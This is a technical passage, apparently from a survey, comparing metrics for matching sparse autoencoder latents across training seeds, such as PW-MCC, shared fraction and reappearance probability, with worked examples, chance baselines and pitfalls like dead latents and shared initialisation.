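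One remedy is to average over both directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for crosscoders, a relative of SAEs that reconstructs several sets of activations from one code. It trains crosscoders with three seeds, computes the share of latents with a match above 0.7 for each of the six ordered pairs of seeds, and averages the six shares. Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of direction but doesn't give the same result as one-to-one matching. In the four-latent example, a cut-off of 0.7 gives 3/4 in one direction and 1/4 in the other, which average to 1/2, while one-to-one matching finds one good pair out of four.

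The same paper compares decoder vectors in the original units of the activations. This matters when training rescales some coordinates more than others, because uneven rescaling changes the angles between vectors.

Nearest-neighbour matching also needs no assignment step, which avoids the cubic running time and lets one process the similarity matrix in blocks without storing all of it. If the two dictionaries have different widths, every column of the wider one still counts in one of the two directions, whereas the MCC leaves out the surplus columns.

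### Shared fraction

Paulo and Belrose count features instead of averaging similarities. Their SAEs start with the decoder equal to the transpose of the encoder, but the two can drift apart during training. They therefore solve the matching problem twice, once on the decoder columns and once on the encoder rows. Write $\pi_{dec}(i)$ and $\pi_{enc}(i)$ for the partners that latent $i$ receives, and $e_i$ and $e'_j$ for the encoder rows of the two runs. Latent $i$ is shared if there is a single latent $j$ for which

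$$\pi_{dec}(i) = \pi_{enc}(i) = j, \qquad \cos(a_i, b_j) \ge 0.7, \qquad \cos(e_i, e'_j) \ge 0.7.$$

The shared fraction is the number of such latents divided by the width. All similarities are signed. If the two autoencoders have equal widths, the fraction is the same for both.

The rule is deliberately conservative, and in principle it can be very strict. In the three-latent example, the decoder matching pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, at similarities of 0.90 and 0.92. Suppose that the encoder similarity is 0.75 for both of these pairs, but 0.85 for $a_1$ with $b_1$ and 0.80 for $a_2$ with $b_2$. The encoder matching then pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$, because their total similarity is higher (1.65 against 1.50). No latent counts as shared, even though both pairs from the decoder matching pass both thresholds.

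Cases like this seem to be rare in real SAEs. When Paulo and Belrose compared two runs on Pythia-160M, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose two matchings agreed and 0.33 for those whose matchings disagreed. Most disagreements therefore involve latents that would have failed the threshold anyway.

Any such count depends on its threshold. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* varied the threshold for several types of SAE trained on GPT-2. As expected, raising it reduced the share of latents that recur, but the SAE types ranked in the same order at every threshold tested. Comparisons between methods can therefore hold across thresholds, at least in that setting, but the percentages mean little unless the threshold is reported with them.

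### Reappearance probability

If two runs share half their latents, every latent could have an even chance of appearing in a new run, or half could always appear and the rest never. One pair of runs cannot distinguish these cases, but many runs make it possible to estimate each latent's chance of appearing.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* picks one run as an anchor and compares it with $N$ others. For each latent $i$ of the anchor, it counts the runs that contain at least one latent with a signed cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, and divides by $N$:

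$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(a_i^{(0)}, a_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result, $\hat{p}_i$, estimates the reappearance probability $p_i$, which is the chance that an independently trained run contains a latent similar to this one. The paper labels a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Its main experiment has 96 runs, so $N = 95$, and a stable latent has a match in at least 91 of the other runs, while an unstable one has a match in at most four. The paper repeats the calculation with five anchors to see how much the choice of anchor matters.

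The labels are more reliable with more runs. With three runs there are two comparisons, so $\hat{p}_i$ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A latent with a true probability of 0.8 has a match in both other runs with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$, in exactly one with probability 0.32, and in neither with probability 0.04. It would therefore usually be wrongly labeled "stable", and occasionally "unstable". With 95 comparisons, it would have 76 matches on average, with a standard deviation of about four, so it would almost never reach the 91 needed for the "stable" label.

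More generally, the standard error of $\hat{p}_i$ is $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/N}$ if the seeds are independent. For a latent with $p_i = 0.5$, this is 0.35 with two comparisons and 0.05 with 95. The cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.95 allow exceptions only when $N$ is at least 20. With fewer comparisons, a single miss prevents a latent from being classed as stable, and a single match prevents it from being classed as unstable.

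Estimating these probabilities takes a manageable amount of compute because the measure uses nearest neighbours. But training 96 SAEs takes a lot of compute, so the method suits research on stability better than routine checks on a new SAE.

### Recurring in every run, or in none

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, set a stricter standard, which is that a latent must have a close counterpart in every other run. In symbols, latent $i$ of run $s$ passes at threshold $\tau$ if

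$$\min_{t \ne s}\; \max_j\; \cos\big(w_i^{(s)}, w_j^{(t)}\big) \ge \tau,$$

where $w$ is the weight vector of a latent. Their SAEs use the same vector in the encoder and the decoder, so there is no second matching that could disagree. They trained three runs with each method and plotted the percentage of latents that passed as $\tau$ went from 0.6 to 0.9.

The percentage covers only a small part of each dictionary. To keep rarely active latents from influencing the result, Chen and colleagues kept only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents, ranked either by their largest activation or by how far that activation stood out from the latent's usual level. Their SAEs have about 66,000 latents, so these groups contain roughly 200 and 33. The choice of group affected which training method was more consistent. Their own method adjusts the latents' biases to control how often they fire, and L1 training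 was more consistent than this method in three of four such groups. A percentage from 33 selected latents is not comparable to a shared fraction over a whole dictionary, even at the same threshold.

Requiring a match in every run also makes the result depend on the number of runs. If the seeds are independent, latent $i$ has a match in all $N$ other runs with probability $p_i^N$, so the expected percentage is the average of $p_i^N$ over the latents. This average falls or stays the same as $N$ grows.

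Paulo and Belrose use the opposite extreme in their nine-run experiment. They compute the share of latents that have no counterpart in any other run, averaged over every choice of base run and every subset of the nine. In the same notation, this is the average of $(1-p_i)^N$, provided that one applies the same matching rule. It also falls as runs are added. The two situations from the start of the previous subsection show how much these measures can differ:

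| | Every latent has $p_i = 0.5$ | Half have $p_i = 1$, half have $p_i = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Matched in one other run, on average | 50% | 50% |
| Matched in both of 2 other runs | 25% | 50% |
| Matched in all of 8 other runs | 0.4% | 50% |
| Matched in none of 8 other runs | 0.4% | 50% |

All four rows follow from the distribution of $p_i$, so a histogram of reappearance probabilities contains the information in the other counts. The histogram can't be recovered from those counts, however. For example, averaging $\hat{p}_i$ over the latents gives the ordinary one-directional shared fraction, which doesn't show how the probabilities vary across latents.

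### Folded parameters

The measures so far treat the length of a decoder column as meaningless. In a JumpReLU SAE, one can choose the length so that it carries information. Balagansky and colleagues do this in SAE Match, their method for matching latents across the layers of Gemma 2. Let latent $i$ have encoder row $e_i$, bias $\beta_i$, decoder column $a_i$ and threshold $\theta_i$. Folding replaces these with

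$$e_i/\theta_i, \qquad \beta_i/\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i a_i, \qquad 1.$$

This is the same rescaling that leaves a ReLU SAE's output unchanged, but it also scales the threshold, so the latent still fires on the same inputs and adds the same vector. If the column had length 1 before, its new length is the size of the smallest contribution the latent can make when it fires.

SAE Match then looks for the one-to-one matching with the smallest squared difference between folded parameters. For the decoder part, write $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde b_j$ for the folded columns. Expanding the square gives

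$$\sum_i \|\tilde a_i - \tilde b_{\pi(i)}\|^2 = \sum_i \|\tilde a_i\|^2 + \sum_j \|\tilde b_j\|^2 - 2\sum_i \langle \tilde a_i, \tilde b_{\pi(i)}\rangle.$$

The first two sums are the same for every matching, so this is the assignment problem behind PW-MCC with dot products in place of absolute cosines. Dot products are useful when latents share a direction but differ in scale. Suppose each run has two parallel latents, with thresholds of 1 and 3. All four cosines between the runs are 1, so both possible matchings have the same total cosine. The dot products total $1 + 9 = 10$ if latents with equal thresholds are matched and $3 + 3 = 6$ if not.

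The drawback of folding is that latents with large thresholds dominate the total. A pair with thresholds of 4 and a cosine of 0.5 adds 8, while a pair with thresholds of 1 and a cosine of 0.9 adds only 0.9. Folding also requires a threshold for each latent, which a TopK SAE doesn't have. It makes most sense for matching between layers, where the typical size of the activations changes. Activations are the same size for two SAEs trained on one layer with different seeds, so folding probably helps less.

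### Matching by activations

Another approach is to run both SAEs on the same text and compare when their latents fire. Let $z_i(t)$ and $z'_j(t)$ be the activations of two latents on token $t$. A natural score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of activations:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t z_i(t)\, z'_j(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t z_i(t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t z'_j(t)^2}}$$

Subtracting each latent's mean first turns this into a correlation. If it matters only whether a latent fires, not how strongly, one can use the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which at least one does. Two latents that each fire on 100 tokens and share 50 of them have a Jaccard similarity of 50/150, or 0.33. Any of these scores can replace the cosine in one-to-one or nearest-neighbour matching.

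This is sometimes the only option. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, compare how different language models represent concepts. The activation vectors of two models may have different numbers of entries, in which case the cosine between their decoder columns is undefined.

For two seeds on one model, comparing activations supplements comparing weights. The result depends on the text used, and rare latents need a lot of it. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens gives only about 100 examples in a sample of ten million. Activations also don't show what a latent adds to the reconstruction, so two latents could fire on exactly the same tokens but push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

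### What decoder-only matching misses

A decoder column determines what a latent adds but not when or how strongly. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* shows this with a control on vision models, which copies an SAE, keeps the decoder unchanged, and moves the encoder rows and their biases to different latents. Every latent in the copy has a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its original, so PW-MCC is also 1. Yet the two latents did not have similar effects on the model in any of the 640 pairs tested.

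To measure the effect, the paper removes a latent's contribution from the activations, lets the rest of the model run, and records the change in the output. It does the same with the latent's match in the other SAE. The pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

When latents were matched between real seeds by decoder cosine, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed in the three settings. Even among pairs with decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7, 41% failed in the worst setting (layer 6 of DINOv2) and 11% in the best. That threshold is close to Paulo and Belrose's rule for a shared feature, which also requires the encoder matching to agree. These were L1-trained SAEs on image models, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

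A cheaper test compares what the two latents add at the SAE's own layer. On token $t$, they contribute $z_i(t)\,a_i$ and $z'_j(t)\,b_j$, with decoder columns of length 1. Let $c$ be the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine of the activations defined above, and $r$ the overall size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. Summing the squared difference over all tokens and dividing by the squared size of the first contribution gives the layer error:

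$$\frac{\sum_t \|z_i(t)\,a_i - z'_j(t)\,b_j\|^2}{\sum_t z_i(t)^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

The error is small only if the latents point the same way and fire on the same tokens with about the same strength. When $c = 1$ and $r = 1$, the error is at most 0.25 only if $\rho$ is at least 0.875.

The formula also shows that the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient, because two latents can count as the same feature while contributing noticeably different vectors. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. At $c = 0.7$, even latents that fire in perfect proportion have an error of at least $1 - 0.49 = 0.51$, about twice the limit of 0.25. To get under that limit, the decoder cosine must be at least 0.87.

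In the experiments, the layer error predicted the outcome of the output test well. A rule requiring a layer error of at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on weights alone, requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, was wrong for 57 to 86. The layer rule was added after the main results were known, but it also did better on new images and on a second sample of latents. Encoder and decoder weights together therefore predict the outcome fairly well, provided that the decoder threshold is much stricter than 0.7.

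### Matching one latent to several

A feature that occupies one latent in one run may be divided among several in another, and no pairwise rule can represent this. Optimal transport is a standard way to allow it. Each latent in $A$ has a unit of weight to distribute over the latents of $B$, and a table $T$ records how much goes where. With equal weights and equal widths, the problem is to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad T_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = \sum_i T_{ij} = 1.$$

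In this plain form, optimal transport adds nothing to one-to-one matching, because Birkhoff's theorem implies that some one-to-one matching always achieves the maximum. It gives different answers only with an addition, such as a term that rewards spreading the weight, or a rule that gives larger weights to latents that fire more often. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) applies the approach to features from different layers of a language model instead of different seeds.

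Some evidence suggests that divided features are not the main reason matches fail. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tried to reproduce each latent's contribution with a combination of latents from the other run. One method added latents one at a time, up to eight, and another fitted a weighted sum of the whole dictionary. In the setting with the most passes, 1,790 of the 2,560 one-to-one matches passed the output test, compared with 1,795 and 1,852 of the combinations. Where the one-to-one match was weak in either its encoder or its decoder, the weighted sums almost never helped, with at most 11 passes per setting.

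Comparing matching methods fairly requires a test that none of them optimises. The Hungarian algorithm, for example, always scores highest on total cosine similarity because it maximises that quantity. *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, an anonymous 2026 submission to the journal TMLR, uses functional tests instead. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it evaluates cosine and optimal-transport matchers by the effects of ablating latents and by replacing a latent with its counterpart.

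### How much the matching rule matters

For decoder similarities, allowing partners to repeat has made little difference. Paulo and Belrose found that their shared fraction was essentially the same with nearest neighbours as with the Hungarian algorithm. The vast majority of latents had the same similarity under both rules, and the exceptions were those whose nearest neighbour already had a partner. When Paulo and Belrose varied the width, $k$ and training length, the mean maximum cosine similarity was only slightly higher than the matched mean and followed very similar trends.

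*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* made the same check on the sets of matched features and found an overlap (intersection divided by union) of 0.978. Any latent that passes the threshold with its one-to-one partner also passes with its nearest neighbour, so the nearest-neighbour set contains the one-to-one set. If the paper's sets consist of latents, only about 2% of those that pass with their nearest neighbour fail when each partner can be used only once.

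Both results come mostly from TopK SAEs trained on small language models, and the four-latent example shows that they need not hold in general. Nearest-neighbour similarities take almost no extra work to compute once the similarity matrix exists, so it makes sense to report them alongside PW-MCC. A large gap between the two would mean that many latents in one run share a nearest neighbour in the other.

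What is compared seems to matter more than how partners are assigned. Switching between two decoder-based rules changed about 2% of matches, while testing strong matches by their effects rejected 11% to 41% of them, though in different models. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* checks decoder similarity against activations, firing overlap and causal effects. It also reports each score next to the same measure's score for random dictionaries, which is necessary because chance-level scores differ between measures.

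| Measure | Partner rule | Sign | Output | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PW-MCC | one-to-one on decoders | ignored | one number per pair of runs | comparing whole dictionaries |
| Mean maximum cosine similarity | nearest neighbour, repeats allowed | usually counts | one number per direction | quick checks and unequal widths |
| Shared fraction | one-to-one on encoders and decoders, which must agree | counts | percentage of latents | a cautious count from two runs |
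| Reappearance probability | nearest neighbour in each of $N$ runs | counts | one number per latent | finding out which latents recur, with 20 or more comparisons |
| Share matched in every other run | nearest neighbour in all runs | counts | percentage of latents | comparing methods with equal numbers of runs |
| Folded parameters | one-to-one, smallest squared difference | counts | list of pairs | JumpReLU SAEs on different layers |
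| Activation matching | most similar firing on shared text | decoder sign ignored | list of pairs with scores | different language models, or checking when latents fire |
| Layer error | takes pairs from another method | counts | one error per pair | checking that matched latents contribute the same thing |

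## What a matching score rewards and penalises

PW-MCC is above zero even for two dictionaries with nothing in common, and it can be well below 1 for two that contain the same features. To interpret a score, you therefore need to know the chance level for dictionaries of that size and, at least roughly, which differences between dictionaries affect the score.

### Chance level for random directions

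Suppose that the columns of both dictionaries point in uniformly random directions in $m$ dimensions. Take a column $a$ and choose coordinates so that it lies along the first axis. To generate a random direction $b$, draw $m$ independent standard normal numbers $g_1, \dots, g_m$ and divide the resulting vector by its length. The cosine similarity of $a$ and $b$ is then $r = g_1/\|g\|$, and rearranging gives

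$$\frac{r\sqrt{m-1}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{g_1}{\sqrt{(g_2^2 + \dots + g_m^2)/(m-1)}}.$$

By definition, the right-hand side has a $t$ distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. With hundreds of dimensions, this distribution is almost normal, so $r$ is close to normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$.

A matching score uses a good partner out of $n$ candidates rather than a random one. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that $|r|$ exceeds $x$. The probability that none of the $n$ candidates exceeds $x$ is $(1-p(x))^n \approx e^{-np(x)}$, so the median of the best similarity is the $x$ at which $n\,p(x) = \ln 2$.

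For Pythia-160M, with $m = 768$ and $n = 16{,}384$, this means $p(x) = 4.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The $t$ variable exceeds 4.12 in magnitude with that probability, and converting back gives

$$x = \frac{4.12}{\sqrt{4.12^2 + 767}} \approx 0.15.$$

The same steps give the other rows below. All of these values are calculations from the $t$ distribution, not published measurements.

| Dimensions $m$ | Width $n$ | Average $\lvert r\rvert$ of a random pair | Typical best $\lvert r\rvert$ among $n$ |
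|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 512 | 16,384 | 0.035 | 0.18 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.029 | 0.15 |
| 2,304 | 65,536 | 0.017 | 0.09 |

The last column is an approximate upper bound on the PW-MCC of two random dictionaries, because one-to-one matching can't pair every latent with its nearest neighbour. This bound depends much more on the dimension than on the width. Quadrupling the width at $m = 768$ raises it only from 0.147 to 0.158, while quadrupling the dimension roughly halves it.

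The same score can therefore mean different things in different networks. *PhysSAE* takes a mean cosine of about 0.35 as a sign that different seeds have found different decompositions. In 2,304 dimensions, 0.35 would still be almost four times the chance level. With 64 dimensions and 512 latents, it would be no better than chance. (In the eight-dimensional synthetic tests of PW-MCC, chance is higher still.)

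Real dictionaries contain pairs at chance level. Song and colleagues sorted the matched pairs of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by similarity, and 345 of the 16,383 pairs were below 0.195. The lowest 34 were below 0.113, which is less than a random column's typical similarity to its nearest neighbour. One would expect such low values if the matching paired these latents with whichever partners were left over.

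This kind of chance has almost no effect on counts above a threshold of 0.7, because in 768 dimensions the probability that a random pair reaches 0.7 is below $10^{-100}$.

### Stricter baselines for real activations

The calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly, but a language model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. An SAE has to reconstruct those activations, so its decoder columns will tend to point toward the high-variance directions in every run, whether or not the runs learn any of the same features.

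Suppose that every column in 768 dimensions has half of its squared length in the same 10-dimensional subspace and is otherwise random. Within that subspace, the cosine of two random directions has a typical magnitude of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. This has a weight of one half in the full cosine, so a random pair has a similarity of about 0.16, which is roughly what the best of 16,384 candidates reaches when directions are evenly spread. With the shared subspace, the best of 16,384 reaches about 0.46. Two runs could therefore get a PW-MCC of around 0.4 even if they had only this subspace in common.

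Real decoders seem to be less lopsided than this on average. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* compared the columns within each dictionary for TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The mean absolute cosine was 0.043 at $k = 40$ and about the same as the random-direction value of 0.035 at $k = 320$. However, an average over all pairs can hide small groups of closely aligned columns, which are the ones that matter for a best match.

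A simple correction is to draw random directions using the covariance of the model's activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated this covariance from 100,000 tokens, drew vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and scaled them to length 1. When they used these vectors as fixed decoders on Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK SAE explained 57% of the variance in the activations, compared with 43% for evenly spread directions, so the covariance clearly carries information. Drawing two such sets with different seeds and matching them like real dictionaries gives a chance level that takes the covariance into account, without training any SAEs.

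Matching the saved starting weights of two independent runs gives another chance level, one that reflects the distribution those weights came from.

The strictest baseline is to train SAEs on a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and randomised the rest. In a third, they used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so no token had a consistent representation.

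In many of these settings, SAEs on the randomised models got reconstruction and automatic-interpretability scores similar to those on the trained model, probably because a random network preserves much of its input's structure. Only the control was near chance on interpretability. Latents on the randomised models tended to fire on one or a few tokens and, unlike the trained model's, did not become less token-specific in later layers.

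Matching scores need the same comparison with a randomised model. Latents that respond to a single common token might well recur in every run, since they reflect the text rather than anything the model computes. If two SAEs agree as well on a randomised model as on the trained one, their agreement on the trained model is no evidence of learned features. Both SAEs in the randomised comparison must be trained on the same randomised weights, for the same reason that ordinary runs must share a language model. Random weights with the same means and variances as the trained weights are probably the best choice, because Heap and colleagues found that they resembled the trained model more closely than the weights from before training did.

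### Rotations, splits and duplicates

Some differences lower a score a lot even when the two dictionaries have much in common. If two runs learn perpendicular pairs of directions in the same plane, with one pair rotated by an angle $\theta$ from the other, the best matching gives a similarity of $\max(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. This is lowest at 45°, where it equals 0.707 and just passes a threshold of 0.7.

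In larger subspaces the loss can be much greater. Let one run learn four perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_4$, and let the other learn

$$\tfrac12(u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4), \quad \tfrac12(u_1+u_2-u_3-u_4), \quad \tfrac12(u_1-u_2+u_3-u_4), \quad \tfrac12(u_1-u_2-u_3+u_4).$$

These are also perpendicular and span the same four dimensions, but every cosine between the runs has a magnitude of 0.5, so PW-MCC is 0.5 and no latent passes the threshold. With 16 directions, the same construction gives a PW-MCC of 0.25. Runs with a low score can therefore still share subspaces, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* argues they do.

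However, two runs can share a subspace without being interchangeable. Latent activations are never negative, so two perpendicular latents can only produce vectors in a quarter of their plane, and a rotated pair covers a different quarter. To be interchangeable, each run would need more latents to cover the rest of the plane.

Splitting is costly for a different reason. Take two dictionaries of ten latents, eight of which match perfectly. The first dictionary has one latent for a general concept and one for an unrelated concept $c$. The second has two specialised latents, each with a similarity of 0.8 to the general one, and nothing for $c$. One specialised latent matches the general one at 0.8, and the other has to pair with $c$ at about 0:

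$$\frac{8(1) + 0.8 + 0}{10} = 0.88.$$

Of the 0.12 lost, 0.02 comes from the imperfect match and 0.10 from the latent left without a counterpart. Nearest-neighbour scores help identify this case. The score from the first dictionary to the second is also 0.88, but the score in the other direction is 0.96 because both specialised latents can match the general one.

Duplicate latents can raise or lower a score. Suppose both runs learn the same nine features with ten latents, but one has two copies of feature 1 and the other has two copies of feature 2. The spare copies have to pair with each other, so PW-MCC is 0.9, while nearest-neighbour similarity is 1 in both directions. Song and colleagues found many near-duplicates in synthetic tests where the SAE had more latents than there were true features.

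A matching score does not penalise a duplicated feature if both runs duplicate it. If every latent in both runs pointed in the same direction, PW-MCC would be 1 even though the dictionaries would be useless. Measuring each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary shows whether a run contains duplicates. One can also merge near-duplicates before comparing runs, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* does at a threshold of 0.7 when it pools the latents of several runs.

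### Dead latents and rare latents

Dead latents count as much as live ones in the mean, and with independent starts they match at about the chance level.

Dead latents can affect comparisons between SAE types. Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.82 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and 0.47 for Standard SAEs. The histogram of matched similarities for the Standard SAE has a peak near zero, which they attribute to dead latents. If live latents matched at 0.82 and dead ones at 0.15, a dead fraction $q$ would give a mean of $0.82 - 0.67q$. Dead latents could then account for the whole gap only if they made up about half the dictionary ($q \approx 0.52$).

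Latents that fire rarely also pull the mean down out of proportion to their use. If 100 latents match at 0.95 and account for 90% of all firing, while 900 rare latents match at 0.45, PW-MCC is 0.50, but the mean weighted by firing would be 0.90.

In real SAEs the difference can be smaller. For a pair of TopK SAEs, Song and colleagues report mean similarity in five firing-rate bands, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. Averaging over latents gives 0.83. Weighting each band by its number of latents and the geometric midpoint of its firing rates gives roughly 0.89.

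Neither average is the correct one. The weighted mean measures how stable the description of a typical token is. But a safety researcher may care most about a feature that fires once in a million tokens, and losing that feature would barely change the weighted mean. Reporting a breakdown by firing rate beside the unweighted mean avoids having to choose. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* takes a related approach, setting a minimum firing rate for the latents it uses to fit a predictor of stability.

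### Opposite directions and unequal widths

Because PW-MCC ignores sign, it gives a latent with direction $u$ and a latent with direction $-u$ a perfect similarity of 1, even though they usually respond to different inputs. If each latent's encoder row points the same way as its decoder column, the two never fire together. For example, only the first fires on an activation of $3u$, and only the second fires on $-3u$.

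If each run has learned both $u$ and $-u$, perhaps for two ends of one scale, all four absolute similarities are 1, so the matching may pair each latent with its opposite. The mean would still be right, but anyone who used the pairs to transfer labels from one run to the other would swap these two labels.

Using signed instead of absolute similarities halves the number of ways to get a high value by chance, but this only lowers the typical best chance match from 0.147 to about 0.142 at the size of Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries. A large gap between the signed and absolute scores therefore means that many matched pairs point in opposite directions.

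When widths differ, the MCC excludes the larger dictionary's unmatched columns, so adding columns to that dictionary can never lower the score. Suppose two dictionaries of 1,000 latents score 0.60 against each other. Adding 9,000 columns to one of them would leave the score at 0.60 or raise it, even if all 9,000 were noise. Dividing the same total similarity by the larger width would instead give a score between 0.06 and 0.10. This version measures overlap between the dictionaries, while the usual one measures how well the larger dictionary contains the smaller. A paper that compares different widths should specify which one it measures.

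### Mean and threshold

Counting the pairs above a threshold can separate dictionaries that have the same mean, though not always in the direction one would want:

| Matched similarities | Mean | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all at 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% | 0% |
| four fifths at 0.95, one fifth at 0.20 | 0.80 | 80% | 80% |
| all at 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% | 0% |

The second dictionary is more useful for most purposes because most of its latents recur closely. None of the first dictionary's latents does, and a cosine of 0.80 is too low for any pair to meet the layer-error limit of 0.25. Yet the first dictionary scores higher with a threshold of 0.7. The last row shows the opposite problem with thresholds, where a tiny change in similarity can move the count from 100% to 0%.

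This is not only a theoretical worry. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* trained SAEs on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with a penalty on large weights. In one setting, the decoder started as the transpose of the encoder and its columns had a fixed length. In the other, the encoder and decoder started separately. The paper reports nearest-neighbour similarities, averaged over both directions, for three seeds:

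| Setting | Mean similarity | Share above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| separate start | 0.51 | 7% |
| transposed start, fixed length | 0.39 | 43% |

The first setting has the higher mean, but the second has six times the share of latents above the threshold. In the second setting, the 43% of latents above the 0.7 threshold contribute at least $0.43 \times 0.7 = 0.30$ to the mean, so the remaining 57% must average no more than about 0.15. A reliable core and a large number of dead latents would produce this pattern.

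The choice of which similarities must pass the threshold can matter even more. With the transposed start and no weight penalty, 48% of latents passed on decoder similarity alone, but only 1.7% met Paulo and Belrose's rule, which also requires the encoders to match.

### Raising a score without better features

The easiest way to raise a score is to start every run from the same weights, which can happen by accident, as it may have with Gemma Scope. A shared start can be detected by tracking PW-MCC during training, because the score begins at 1 and then stays there or falls, instead of rising from the chance level as it does when runs start independently.

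When two runs start from the same weights, how far their matching score falls depends on how far their decoders move. Korznikov and colleagues found that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, even though most decoder columns had barely changed direction by then. After 10% of training, the cosine between a column and its starting direction was typically still around 0.8. If the columns in the two runs drift in unrelated ways, each will have a similarity of about $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ to its counterpart. Briefly trained SAEs could therefore look fairly stable even if they share little besides their starting weights.

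Keeping two runs' decoders close to the same starting directions guarantees a high score. Korznikov and colleagues trained some SAEs with the decoder frozen at random directions, and others with "soft-frozen" decoders, whose columns had to keep a cosine of at least $\tau$ with their starting directions. If two decoder columns each have a cosine of at least $\tau$ with the same starting direction, the angle between them is at most $2\arccos\tau$, so their cosine is at least $2\tau^2 - 1$. The last column of the table applies this formula to two runs with a shared start. The rest are the paper's results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing tests how well a single latent identifies a concept such as sentiment, and causal editing tests whether changing latents alters one fact about a subject and leaves others alone.

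| Decoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing | Lowest possible PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 | no guarantee |
| soft-frozen, $\tau = 0.80$ | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.28 |
| soft-frozen, $\tau = 0.90$ | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 | 0.62 |
| soft-frozen, $\tau = 0.95$ | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 | 0.805 |
| frozen, evenly spread | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 | 1 |

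Tightening the restriction raises the guaranteed score but worsens reconstruction. A paper that reported only PW-MCC and sparse probing could make the frozen decoder look successful.

Korznikov and colleagues are somewhat generous in concluding that their restricted SAEs match fully trained ones on standard tests. Across their models and layers, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Still, the gaps in probing and editing are often small, given how little the restricted SAEs' decoders have learned.

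With independent starts, a matching score separates these cases much more sharply. Two frozen, evenly spread decoders on Gemma-2-2B would score about 0.09. For soft-frozen decoders with $\tau = 0.80$, suppose a column in each run moves as far as the constraint allows towards the same feature $f$. In 2,304 dimensions, the starting directions $s$ and $s'$ are almost perpendicular to $f$ and to each other, so the columns are roughly $0.8s + 0.6f$ and $0.8s' + 0.6f$, and their cosine is about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$.

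Song and colleagues report a matching score of 0.74 for JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer of the same model. If the SAEs' starting weights were independent, as different seeds should ensure, most of the decoder columns must have moved far from where they began. So the early plateau that Korznikov and colleagues observed probably doesn't apply to the final decoders of SAEs like these, even if reconstruction improves mostly before the decoders have moved far.

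The remaining way to raise a score is to have fewer latents. Take a dictionary of 1,000 latents, with 200 that match at 0.95 and 800 at 0.25, for a mean of 0.39. Removing 700 of the unstable ones gives

$$\frac{200(0.95) + 100(0.25)}{300} \approx 0.72,$$

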